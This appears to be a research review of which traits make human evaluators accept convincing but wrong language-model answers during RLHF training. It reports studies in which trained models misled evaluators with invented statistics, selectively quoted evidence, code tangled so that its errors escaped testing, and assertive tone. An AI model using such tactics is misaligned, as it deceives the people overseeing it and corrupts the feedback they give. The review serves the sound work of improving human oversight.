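# Which evaluator traits predict being fooled by convincing but wrong model answers

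## What does it mean for an evaluator to be fooled, and how is it measured?

Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human judgments. People called evaluators (also raters, annotators or labelers) mark a model's answers as right or wrong, or choose the better of two, and the company then adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones they approved. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If an evaluator accepts a wrong answer because it is convincing, the model is trained to write more answers like it.

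Some evaluators presumably make this mistake less often than others. Psychologists have studied for decades why some people believe false claims that others reject, and they have tests for several traits that might explain the difference, such as the habit of checking one's first thought. More recently, researchers have shown people AI answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and recorded who accepted the wrong ones. If a short test could identify people who are hard to fool, a company could use it to hire evaluators. Finding out whether one can requires a clear definition of being fooled, which a count of errors does not provide.

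### From a judgment to a reward

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the three stages of the standard procedure for training a language model on human preferences. First, a company trains the model to imitate good example answers. Second, evaluators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the company trains a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives any answer a single number, the reward. Third, the company trains the language model to write answers that get a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The company uses a reward model because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and training needs far more of them than people could provide.

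In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things: whether an answer is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time thinks it is correct, and what a model trained to stand in for that evaluator predicts. Developers want correct answers but train on the prediction, which reproduces the evaluators' tendency to miss certain errors. For example, in a pilot for one of their experiments, people checking programs wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore gave the full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests on file. A program that works on small numbers but breaks on large ones can therefore get the same reward as one that always works.

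How much does training magnify a lean in the judgments? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an answer. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, but the algebra holds for any feature an answer can have. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of an evaluator preferring answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

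P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Training then multiplies the model's original probability of giving each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one. β sets how strongly training changes the probabilities.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly but plainly half the time and wrongly but persuasively the other half, and evaluators prefer the persuasive answer in 60% of comparisons. The reward model will score the persuasive answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the correct one. With β at 1, the trained model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time. With β at 5, it does so 88% of the time, so a mild preference among evaluators becomes a much stronger tendency in the model. If evaluators chose the correct answer 60% of the time instead, the same arithmetic would favor the correct answer. The formula describes an ideal end point that real training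 only approximates. Under it, a model that never gives the persuasive wrong answer before training won't give it afterward.

Training a model on evaluators' scores can reward it for fooling them, most clearly on questions it cannot solve. All its answers to those questions are wrong, so it can score higher only by giving the ones evaluators catch least often. Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model had this kind of training than before.

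### Three ways to accept a wrong answer

A researcher needs to know which answers were wrong to say that an evaluator was fooled. The answer treated as correct for scoring is called the gold label. In the reading-comprehension half of the study by Wen and colleagues, groups of three to five people set the gold labels without a time limit, while the evaluators under study had three minutes. In the programming half, the gold labels came from an average of 34 tests per program. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as correct. Some papers call it the false positive rate or the false-alarm rate.

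Two people can have the same false acceptance rate for different reasons. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, distinguish three. A person with poor discernment cannot tell true claims from false ones, so they accept many false claims and reject many true ones. A person with a low acceptance threshold accepts nearly all claims, whether true or false. A person may also lower the threshold only for claims that suit what they already believe, which psychologists call myside bias. Gawronski and colleagues were writing about news and political claims, but an evaluator who accepts or rejects a chatbot's answer faces the same decision.

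This distinction matters because a trait may be related to one of these and not the others. For example, *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of false claims in which cognitive reflection was associated with better discernment but had no robust link to threshold or myside bias.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, puts numbers on all three. As Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains it, each item leaves an impression of some strength on the person judging. Applied to answers, correct ones feel more right on average than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap, so some wrong answers feel very right indeed. The evaluator draws a line somewhere and accepts whatever feels stronger than that. Let H be the share of correct answers the evaluator accepts and F the share of wrong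 ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") is discernment: the distance between the average correct answer and the average wrong one, as the evaluator experiences them. The quantity c is the threshold, the distance of the evaluator's line from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c belongs to a strict evaluator and a negative c to a lenient one. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, apply the same two formulas to true and false political statements.

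Consider two invented evaluators.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (H) | 80% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 40% | 20% |
| Discernment (d′) | about 1.10 | about 1.10 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Accuracy when half the answers are correct | 70% | 70% |

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, each judge 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. A accepts 40 wrong answers and rejects 20 correct ones, while B accepts 20 wrong answers and rejects 40 correct ones. B looks twice as hard to fool, but is no better at telling right from wrong, since both judge 140 of the 200 answers correctly.

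Accuracy doesn't show any of this, and it also changes with the proportion of answers that are correct. If nine in ten are correct, A scores 78% and B scores 62%. If only three in ten are correct, A scores 66% and B scores 74%. A company that ranked its evaluators by accuracy would therefore put A or B first depending on how good the model was at the time. Wixted makes the same criticism of accuracy using two hypothetical people in a memory test, who have the same d′ of 2.0 but score 84% and 74%.

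Whether the company should prefer B depends on what it asks evaluators to do. Suppose they mark single answers as acceptable or not, and the reward is the share who accept. A wrong answer then earns 0.4 from evaluators like A and 0.2 from evaluators like B. If an honest "I don't know" earned 0.3, bluffing would earn more than honesty under A and less under B, so the false acceptance rate matters directly here. But B's strictness also reduces the reward for correct answers, from 0.8 under A to 0.6, and the ones that suffer are likely to be those that are right but hard to verify. When the model has a correct answer to give, B gives it no more incentive to do so than A does, because the average correct answer earns 0.4 more than the average wrong one under both.

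When an evaluator compares two answers, their threshold for accepting an answer doesn't matter. Wixted notes that a person who must choose between two items simply picks the one that gives the stronger impression. On the theory's standard assumptions, evaluators A and B would each choose the correct answer over the wrong one about 78% of the time. Because RLHF commonly relies on comparisons, discernment is usually the trait to look for in an evaluator, and a low false acceptance rate that comes from suspicion alone is much less useful than it seems.

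Myside bias can still affect evaluators when they compare two answers. Gawronski and colleagues measure it as the threshold for uncongenial claims minus the threshold for congenial ones. An evaluator who treats agreeable answers as A does and disagreeable answers as B does would have a discernment of 1.10 for both kinds and a myside bias of 0.29 − (−0.29), or about 0.59. If that bias carries over to pairs, it gives the agreeable answer an advantage. When the agreeable answer is wrong, the evaluator picks the correct one only about 64% of the time, down from 78% without the bias.

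All these measures require both correct and wrong answers, because researchers who show people only wrong answers can't distinguish a skilled evaluator from one who rejects everything. Wixted describes testing with only one class of items as a surprisingly common mistake. In a small sample, someone may accept none of 25 wrong answers, giving an F of zero, for which z is undefined. Researchers then substitute half an error (0.5/25, or 0.02). The formulas also assume that people's impressions of correct answers vary as much as their impressions of wrong ones. When this isn't true, the area under a curve that plots H against F at many thresholds is a safer measure of discernment.

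### The traits and how researchers test for them

The cognitive reflection test (CRT) consists of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. The best-known one asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. The test is meant to measure whether people check a first thought before acting on it, which is close to what an evaluator must do with a fluent wrong answer. Researchers dispute how much it differs from an ordinary intelligence test. *Italian adaptation and validation of the International Cognitive Ability Resource* notes that CRT scores rise with scores on cognitive ability tests, and cites researchers who conclude that the CRT is essentially a cognitive ability test itself.

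Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire containing statements such as "I prefer complex questions to simple ones". That statement is from the 18-statement version in *Effects of generating versus evaluating distant analogies on subsequent relational integration*, where people answered on a scale from 1 to 7. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a need for cognition questionnaire with people who had taken advice from AI assistants, some of which argued for wrong answers.

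Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, give the sample item "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". Stanovich and Toplak, who spent 25 years developing such a scale, call it a paradox that high scorers do not show less myside bias. Scores may also depend too much on how the items are worded. Religious respondents seem to read "belief" as their faith, while secular ones may think of something they would give up easily. In one study that Stanovich and Toplak review, replacing "belief" with "opinion" weakened the scale's correlation with religious belief from −.42 to −.20.

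Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned facts. A typical test question is to find the next number in the series 3, 6, 11, 18 (27, because the steps grow by two). In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured it with 13 questions in two minutes. They also measured trust in AI with three items from an older scale of trust in automation, which contains statements like "I can trust the system". Participants solved seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) with the help of a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, so the CRT was the task and not a separate measure of the person.

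Researchers do not always distinguish self-reported expertise from expertise measured by a test. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) measured something close to both in 1,325 Finns. Participants rated their familiarity with the rules of argument, from "not at all" to "very much (many university courses)", and took a test of scientific reasoning, which covers principles such as that a correlation does not establish a cause. They then rated how well 50 fallacious arguments justified their conclusions. Self-reported familiarity correlated only −.15 with accepting the fallacies, while tested reasoning correlated −.39.

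The comparison is imperfect because the self-report and the test cover different subjects. The acceptance score also averages only the ratings of fallacies and leaves out the 20 strong arguments, which served as filler, so an evaluator who rated everything harshly would appear skilled. Still, the gap is wide enough that a résumé looks like a weak substitute for a test. Wen and colleagues recruited evaluators who mostly described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, then checked their skills through their error rates on the task itself.

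### Lasting traits and passing states

A trait is a lasting difference between people. Shaw and Nave describe need for cognition as a stable tendency that a person brings to every task. A state is temporary, so the same evaluator may be alert in the morning and tired by late afternoon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise, instructions and interface design among the factors that change human judgments.

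Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that evaluators' temporary states, such as tiredness, deserve more attention than they get. Errors from tiredness average out as labels accumulate if evaluators are tired at random times and tiredness pushes their choices in no particular direction, but errors persist if working conditions push many evaluators the same way for weeks. Suppose rested evaluators prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time and tired evaluators do so 60% of the time. If half the labels come from tired evaluators, the reward model learns from an even split, and collecting ten times as many labels doesn't change that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not yet measured the effect in real training data. The same arithmetic applies to a trait that most of a company's evaluators share.

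A company can hire for a trait, but it has to manage a temporary state, with shorter shifts or more time per answer. Researchers have trouble telling the two apart. Shaw and Nave gave their questionnaires and the two-minute intelligence test right after the main task in the same session, which is common and convenient. But a participant who slept badly may do poorly on both the task and the test, and the resulting correlation will look like the effect of a trait.

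## How often are evaluators fooled, and how much do they differ?

In the experiments below, people accepted between 13% and 70% of the wrong answers they saw, depending on the task and on how persuasive the answers were. Some people scored much better than others, but the real differences in ability are probably smaller than the differences in scores. In the experiments that compared individuals, each person judged a few dozen answers at most, and with so few, luck alone can produce a wide gap between the best and worst scores.

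### Wrong answers before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested on people whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They trained two small open models. One, based on Meta's Llama 2, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other, DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.

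Thirty-five freelancers from the hiring site Upwork judged the reading answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The freelancers could see the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), more than most people can read in the three minutes they had. The students had ten minutes and could run each program on inputs of their own. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, a verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, and less confident verdicts earned amounts in between. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Evaluators who chose "unsure" counted as not accepting the answer, so the false acceptance rates include only people who leaned towards believing it.

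| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair. They rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming, while the share of correct answers barely changed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the freelancers did worse than chance.

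Evaluators lost some of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If they had only become more lenient, they would have accepted more of the correct answers too. We can check this using the first two rows of the table. If the share of correct answers stays the same, half the sum of the two changes is the increase in wrong answers accepted, and half the difference is the increase in correct answers accepted. For programming, that comes to about 14 more wrong programs accepted per 100 judged and no more correct ones. For reading, it is 8 to 11 more wrong answers accepted per 100, with correct acceptances up by one under the general reward and down by about five under the task-specific reward.

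The evaluators hadn't stopped trying, either. The freelancers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and the false acceptance rate rose far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, made the wrong answers convincing.

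### What the convincing answers had in common

Before RLHF, the reading model's wrong answers were often easy to recognize. It might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B, or quote evidence unrelated to its claim. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent throughout, and their errors about cause and effect were subtler. The model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but afterwards the invented evidence was plausible. In one answer about open-access journals, the trained model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong option, which could fool even an evaluator who checked the quotations.

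Training made the programs' mistakes harder for students to find. Students often looked first for code that would crash on unusual input, and the trained model wrote less of it. It also split its programs into fewer named parts and used more tangled logic, so students gave up following the code and relied on a few tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The student still caught the mistake in the original model's program, because its layout was clear, but missed the problems in the trained model's program, which passed every test the student wrote.

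An evaluator who is good at catching obvious errors may therefore be no better than others at catching convincing ones. A company that screens evaluators on answers from an untrained model could be selecting for the wrong skill.

### Was the training realistic?

The best-documented challenge to these results is *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, in which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens before the model saw it. When they used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it rated the shortened text insufficient to settle the answer for 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never received the passage at all. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound right but not to answer correctly. When they repeated the original training with the general reward, the model ended up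 choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, as it had when they repeated the original training. That suggests the result depends on details of the set-up. They did not repeat the task-specific version or the programming version. The code for the programming version also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, though they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

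Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, since having three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage isn't much better than not having it. But the original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention the cuts. A developer who wanted correct answers would also try to avoid them.

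Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, and their findings don't undermine its results about people. Evaluators who were paid to be accurate accepted 65–70% of those wrong answers to the reading questions. But it is uncertain how often normal training produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are much too large.

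### Confident wording

An answer's tone alone can also make evaluators miss errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. The models summarized news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true rate.

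The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors regardless of tone. Their rate was about 5 percentage points below the researchers' for cautious answers, 16 points below for answers without a tone instruction, and 22 points below for assertive ones. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than those without a tone instruction, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. These comparisons exclude refusals, which were far more common when the model was told to be cautious. The researchers knew what they were looking for and admit that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased, so the gaps are estimates.

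A separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answer seemed. The correlation can't show whether assertiveness raised the ratings or better answers sounded more assertive. However, in an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues found that a factual error lowered the quality score much less than a refusal did. Training a model on such scores can therefore reward it for answering confidently when it is unsure.

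Crowdworkers also let a general impression affect their judgment of the facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a request with an answer the model had written for a different one. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge truth regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers. They also agreed with one another least about factual errors, with an agreement score of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Checking a fact takes more work than spotting a refusal, which leaves more room for people to differ.

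### The best judges

Wen and colleagues say little about how their evaluators differed. They did not study people of varying ability, and they removed the weakest before the experiment began. They hired 45 freelancers and kept 35 after a trial of ten answers each, dropping those with very low accuracy and especially those who agreed blindly with the model. They also hired 20 students and kept ten, dropping some for carelessness and others for submitting what looked like ChatGPT's work. Most of the remaining evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The error rate didn't rise for about a quarter of the freelancers, who may have been harder to fool or just lucky.

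*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on individuals. Its 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and advisers. Each judge answered a question about a science fiction story they had not read. In consultancy, one adviser who had read the story argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. In debate, two such advisers argued for opposite answers. Advisers could show the judge short quotations, which the software verified, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop.

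Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted that answer 40% of the time. When GPT-4 did so, they accepted it only 13% of the time, because the model was bad at deception and often repeated quotations. They also rejected GPT-4's answer in 26% of the consultancies where that answer was correct.

Judges appear to differ a lot in skill. The two best made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, while the other judges were right about 79% of the time. Everyone in the top half of the group was right at least 90% of the time.

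To see how much of this could be luck, suppose that each of the top two judged 18 debates and that every judge has the same true accuracy of 84%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a judge's score and their true accuracy, is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 18) ≈ 0.086

or nearly 9 percentage points. Scores anywhere from 67% to 100% would then be unremarkable. For a harder task with a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error over 18 items is 11.5 points.

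Two average judges chosen in advance would have about a 0.2% chance (0.84³⁶) of getting all 36 debates right. But Michael and colleagues singled these two out afterwards because of their scores, so the relevant probability is that at least two of the participants would have perfect scores. One average judge has about a 4.3% chance (0.84¹⁸) of getting 18 out of 18. If all 19 participants had judged 18 debates each, the chance of at least two perfect scores would be about 20%. There were only 154 human debates, enough for eight or nine judges at that rate, which lowers the chance to about 5%. The perfect record is therefore some evidence of real skill, but much weaker evidence than if the two judges had been chosen in advance.

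Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates how much judges differ beyond what chance would produce. Converted to percentages, its estimates imply that in human debates, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right about 90% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below average about 79%. With a human consultant, the figures are 86% and 60%. With GPT-4 as consultant, they are 97% and 52%, but these come from only 76 sessions, and the true gap could be much smaller.

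If the estimate for debates is right, the most likely true accuracy of someone who got 18 out of 18 is also about 90%. A company that hired the two champions should expect them to be wrong in one debate out of ten, which is better than average but worse than their perfect records. The company would need about 340 judgments from one judge to measure that judge's accuracy with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

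### Lone advisers and wrong answers

Judges seem to differ more when nobody contradicts a wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with language models as the advisers. For each argument, the software generated 16 versions and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. The 21 human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Accuracy varied most from judge to judge when a lone consultant argued for the wrong answer. When the consultant argued for the right answer, it varied about as much as in debate.

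However, chance alone would produce the same pattern. In the main experiment, judges made 953 judgments, or about 45 each on average, of which roughly 23 were debates and 11 were consultancies with a wrong answer. If every judge had a true accuracy of 88% in debates, the standard error of a judge's score would be about 7 points. With a true accuracy of 70% in consultancies with a wrong answer, which is a guess, it would be about 14 points. Equally skilled judges would therefore appear to differ about twice as much in those consultancies as in debates. Khan and colleagues describe the spread as very high, so real differences may well add to it, but the pattern alone doesn't establish them.

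But the researchers started with 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. Unscreened evaluators probably differ more.

Khan and colleagues also averaged each judge's accuracy across the two kinds of consultancy, so that a judge who distrusted every consultant would not appear skilled. These averages still varied more between judges than accuracy in debates did.

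Khan and colleagues read through every wrong verdict and found that in 74% of those from consultancies, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal the passage that would have settled the question. The judge had gone along with the consultant without any plausible evidence in only 14%. Michael and colleagues sorted their judges' mistakes in a similar way and found a failure to extract key evidence in 52%. Most of these judges lacked a fact the consultant was hiding and weren't especially gullible, so knowing what to ask for may protect a judge more than a skeptical temperament does.

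Judges also didn't all make the same mistakes. When Khan and colleagues combined six judges' verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Voting can't help with a question that every judge gets wrong, so many of the errors must have been specific to particular judges or sessions. Khan and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the gain came from canceling out judges' lapses rather than weak arguments by the honest debater.

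### Lessons from lie detection

Psychologists who study lying have argued about individual differences for much longer. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined many experiments in which people judged whether someone was telling the truth. On average, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. They believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, which gives a discernment (d′) of about 0.2, compared with 1.1 for the two invented evaluators in the previous section.

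Bond and DePaulo also found that this small advantage over guessing was about 0.40 of the standard deviation between judges. An advantage of 4 points therefore implies that judges' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. People who were all guessing would show just as much variation if each judged 25 statements, so a spread of this size doesn't by itself show that judges differ in ability.

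In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, Bond and DePaulo (2008) concluded that people differ more in credulity, meaning how ready they are to believe others, than in how accurately they tell lies from truths. Other researchers disputed the analysis, and Bond and DePaulo replied the same year. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, a different psychologist, Gary Bond (2008), tested students and law enforcement staff on videotaped statements by paroled felons. He identified two correctional officers as experts, both over 80% accurate in the first of two assessments. A few exceptional judges may exist even if most people are about equally bad, but to find them an employer would have to test a great many candidates and retest the best ones to rule out luck.

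If evaluators of AI answers resemble judges of lies, a trait that predicts who accepts fewer wrong answers will often predict who accepts fewer answers of any kind. But there is some reason to expect evaluators to differ more in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone watching a stranger on video has little to go on besides manner and plausibility, while an evaluator can run a program, search a passage or ask for another quotation. Michael and colleagues' estimates suggest that people differ in how well they do these things.

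## Who is fooled by false news?

Psychologists have far more data on how people judge false news than on how they judge wrong answers from AI. In the usual experiment, participants read a few dozen headlines, about half of them false, and say whether each one is true. They also take tests of traits such as cognitive reflection. Researchers can check whether a trait correlates with discernment, threshold or both.

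*When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* reanalyzes data from one of the best-known experiments on false news, by the psychologists Pennycook and Rand. In 2017 they recruited 843 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant rated the accuracy of 15 true headlines from mainstream news and 15 false ones from a fact-checking site. A third of the headlines favored Republicans, a third favored Democrats and the rest were neutral. Participants with higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones.

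### The combined results of 31 experiments

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pools the raw data from 31 such experiments, all in the United States, covering 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people. On average, participants were right 68% of the time and had no bias towards accepting or rejecting headlines.

| Comparison | Difference in discernment | Difference in readiness to accept |
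|---|---|---|
| High vs. low CRT score | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older vs. younger | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| More vs. less education | +0.07 (no clear effect) | +0.10 |
| Republicans vs. Democrats | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| Women vs. men | +0.01 (no clear effect) | −0.07 |
| Headline suits vs. opposes one's politics | +0.10 (no clear effect) | +0.29 |
| Familiar vs. unfamiliar headline | +0.16 (no clear effect) | +1.03 |

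Readiness to accept is the threshold c with its sign reversed, so −0.19 means the threshold is 0.19 higher. For the CRT, age, education and political fit, "high" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

According to the model, someone with a high CRT score would accept 74% of true headlines and 19% of false ones, while someone with a low score would accept 69% and 36%. Their accuracy would be 77% and 67%, respectively. If they had to pick the true headline from a pair, much as evaluators often pick the better of two answers, they would be right about 86% and 73% of the time. These figures are for a typical person and a typical headline. Variation among people and headlines pulls averages towards 50%, so the gap in raw accuracy is probably closer to 9 points than 10.

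People aged about 57 and people aged about 26 would both accept about 71% of true headlines, but the older group would accept 21% of false ones, compared with 33% for the younger. Sultan and colleagues suggest that older people may do better because they have more knowledge, a larger vocabulary or a greater interest in news. They also warn that older people who take part in online studies are probably more comfortable online than others their age. If the advantage comes from following the news, there is little reason to expect it to help someone check a computer program.

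Surprisingly, more educated people were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and were slightly more inclined to believe both. But the model estimates each trait's effect while holding the others fixed. If education goes with better judgment mainly because educated people are more reflective, that benefit will appear in the estimate for the CRT. Götz, Koo and colleagues at the University of British Columbia gave a test of susceptibility to misinformation to more than 66,000 people in 24 countries, and found that less educated people did worse, as did young people and conservatives. Education may therefore matter somewhat, especially outside the United States, but a person's CRT score appears to be a better predictor.

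Republicans would be right about 68% of the time and Democrats about 75%. Some of this gap may come from the headlines. Sultan and colleagues cite evidence that false news tends to favor Republican positions and true news Democratic ones. If so, readers who believe headlines that suit their politics will seem worse at telling true news from false if they are Republicans and better if they are Democrats. The model adjusts for whether a headline suits the reader's politics, which should remove part of this distortion but perhaps not all.

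Familiarity had by far the largest effect on readiness to accept, although only six of the experiments measured it. For someone with average discernment, a shift of 1.03 would raise the false acceptance rate from about 13% to 47%. People find a claim easier to take in when they have seen it before, and they tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. Sultan and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened at every level of cognitive ability, and even when people knew enough to judge the claim correctly.

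Where participants were recruited mattered almost as much as their CRT scores. Discernment was 0.60 higher among people recruited on Mechanical Turk than among people from Lucid, another supplier of survey participants. Sultan and colleagues don't know whether the Mechanical Turk workers were more attentive, more experienced or better screened. A company that hires evaluators might gain as much from choosing the right supplier as from testing candidates.

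### Which traits go with which weakness?

Hubeny and colleagues tested many more traits and also measured myside bias. They gave 15 measures of personality and thinking style to two groups. One group of 274 Americans then judged 80 political headlines, and another of 222 people, mostly British, judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. In each set, half the items were true, and half favored one side of the issue and half the other.

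Four traits were related to discernment in both studies, even after the researchers allowed for which side participants were on: cognitive reflection, actively open-minded thinking, bullshit receptivity and conspiracy mentality. Bullshit receptivity is psychologists' term for the tendency to find deep meaning in randomly generated sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to believe in secret plots. The table gives the correlations.

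| Trait | Discernment (politics / vaccines) | False acceptance rate (politics / vaccines) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | .30 / .32 | −.19 / −.27 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .28 / .37 | −.31 / −.36 |
| Bullshit receptivity | −.25 / −.22 | .29 / .24 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −.14 / −.48 | .31 / .39 |

A correlation of .30 is useful but far from decisive. If a company hired only people in the top half on the CRT, about 60% of them would be in the top half on discernment, compared with 50% if it hired at random. Testing for all four traits might not help much more. Hubeny and colleagues separated what the four have in common, which they call reflective open-mindedness, from what is particular to each. Only the common part predicted discernment in both studies.

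The CRT's effect is also smaller here. These correlations imply a difference in discernment of about 0.29 for politics and 0.44 for vaccines between people one standard deviation above and below the average CRT score, compared with 0.66 in the combined data. One possible reason is that Hubeny and colleagues showed the political headlines as plain text without a source. In many experiments on fake news, the true headlines come from well-known outlets and the false ones from dubious websites, so reflective people may do well partly because they pay attention to the source, as Gawronski and colleagues point out. Sultan and colleagues found that discernment was 0.44 higher when headlines came with their sources.

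None of the 15 traits was reliably related to threshold or myside bias. Hubeny and colleagues had expected ten of them, including self-esteem, narcissism and intellectual humility, to predict myside bias. A few correlations appeared in one study, but they disappeared or changed direction in the other.

This matters because threshold and myside bias have a lot to do with being fooled. Hubeny and colleagues calculated threshold, myside bias and discernment from half the items and used them to predict which falsehoods a person accepted in the other half. For political headlines, threshold was the best predictor, with standardized coefficients between −.49 and −.67, compared with −.14 to −.32 for discernment. For items about vaccines, threshold was the weakest of the three predictors in most comparisons.

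The difference probably has more to do with the two sets of items than with anything general about politics or vaccines. Participants' thresholds varied about twice as much for political headlines as for vaccines (standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.24). The political headlines also measured threshold more reliably than discernment (reliabilities of .91 and .68), while the vaccine items measured discernment more reliably (.85 against .71). A measure can't predict much if people barely differ on it or if it contains a lot of noise. A company couldn't learn from these studies which weakness its own evaluators have, and would need to test them on answers like the ones they will judge.

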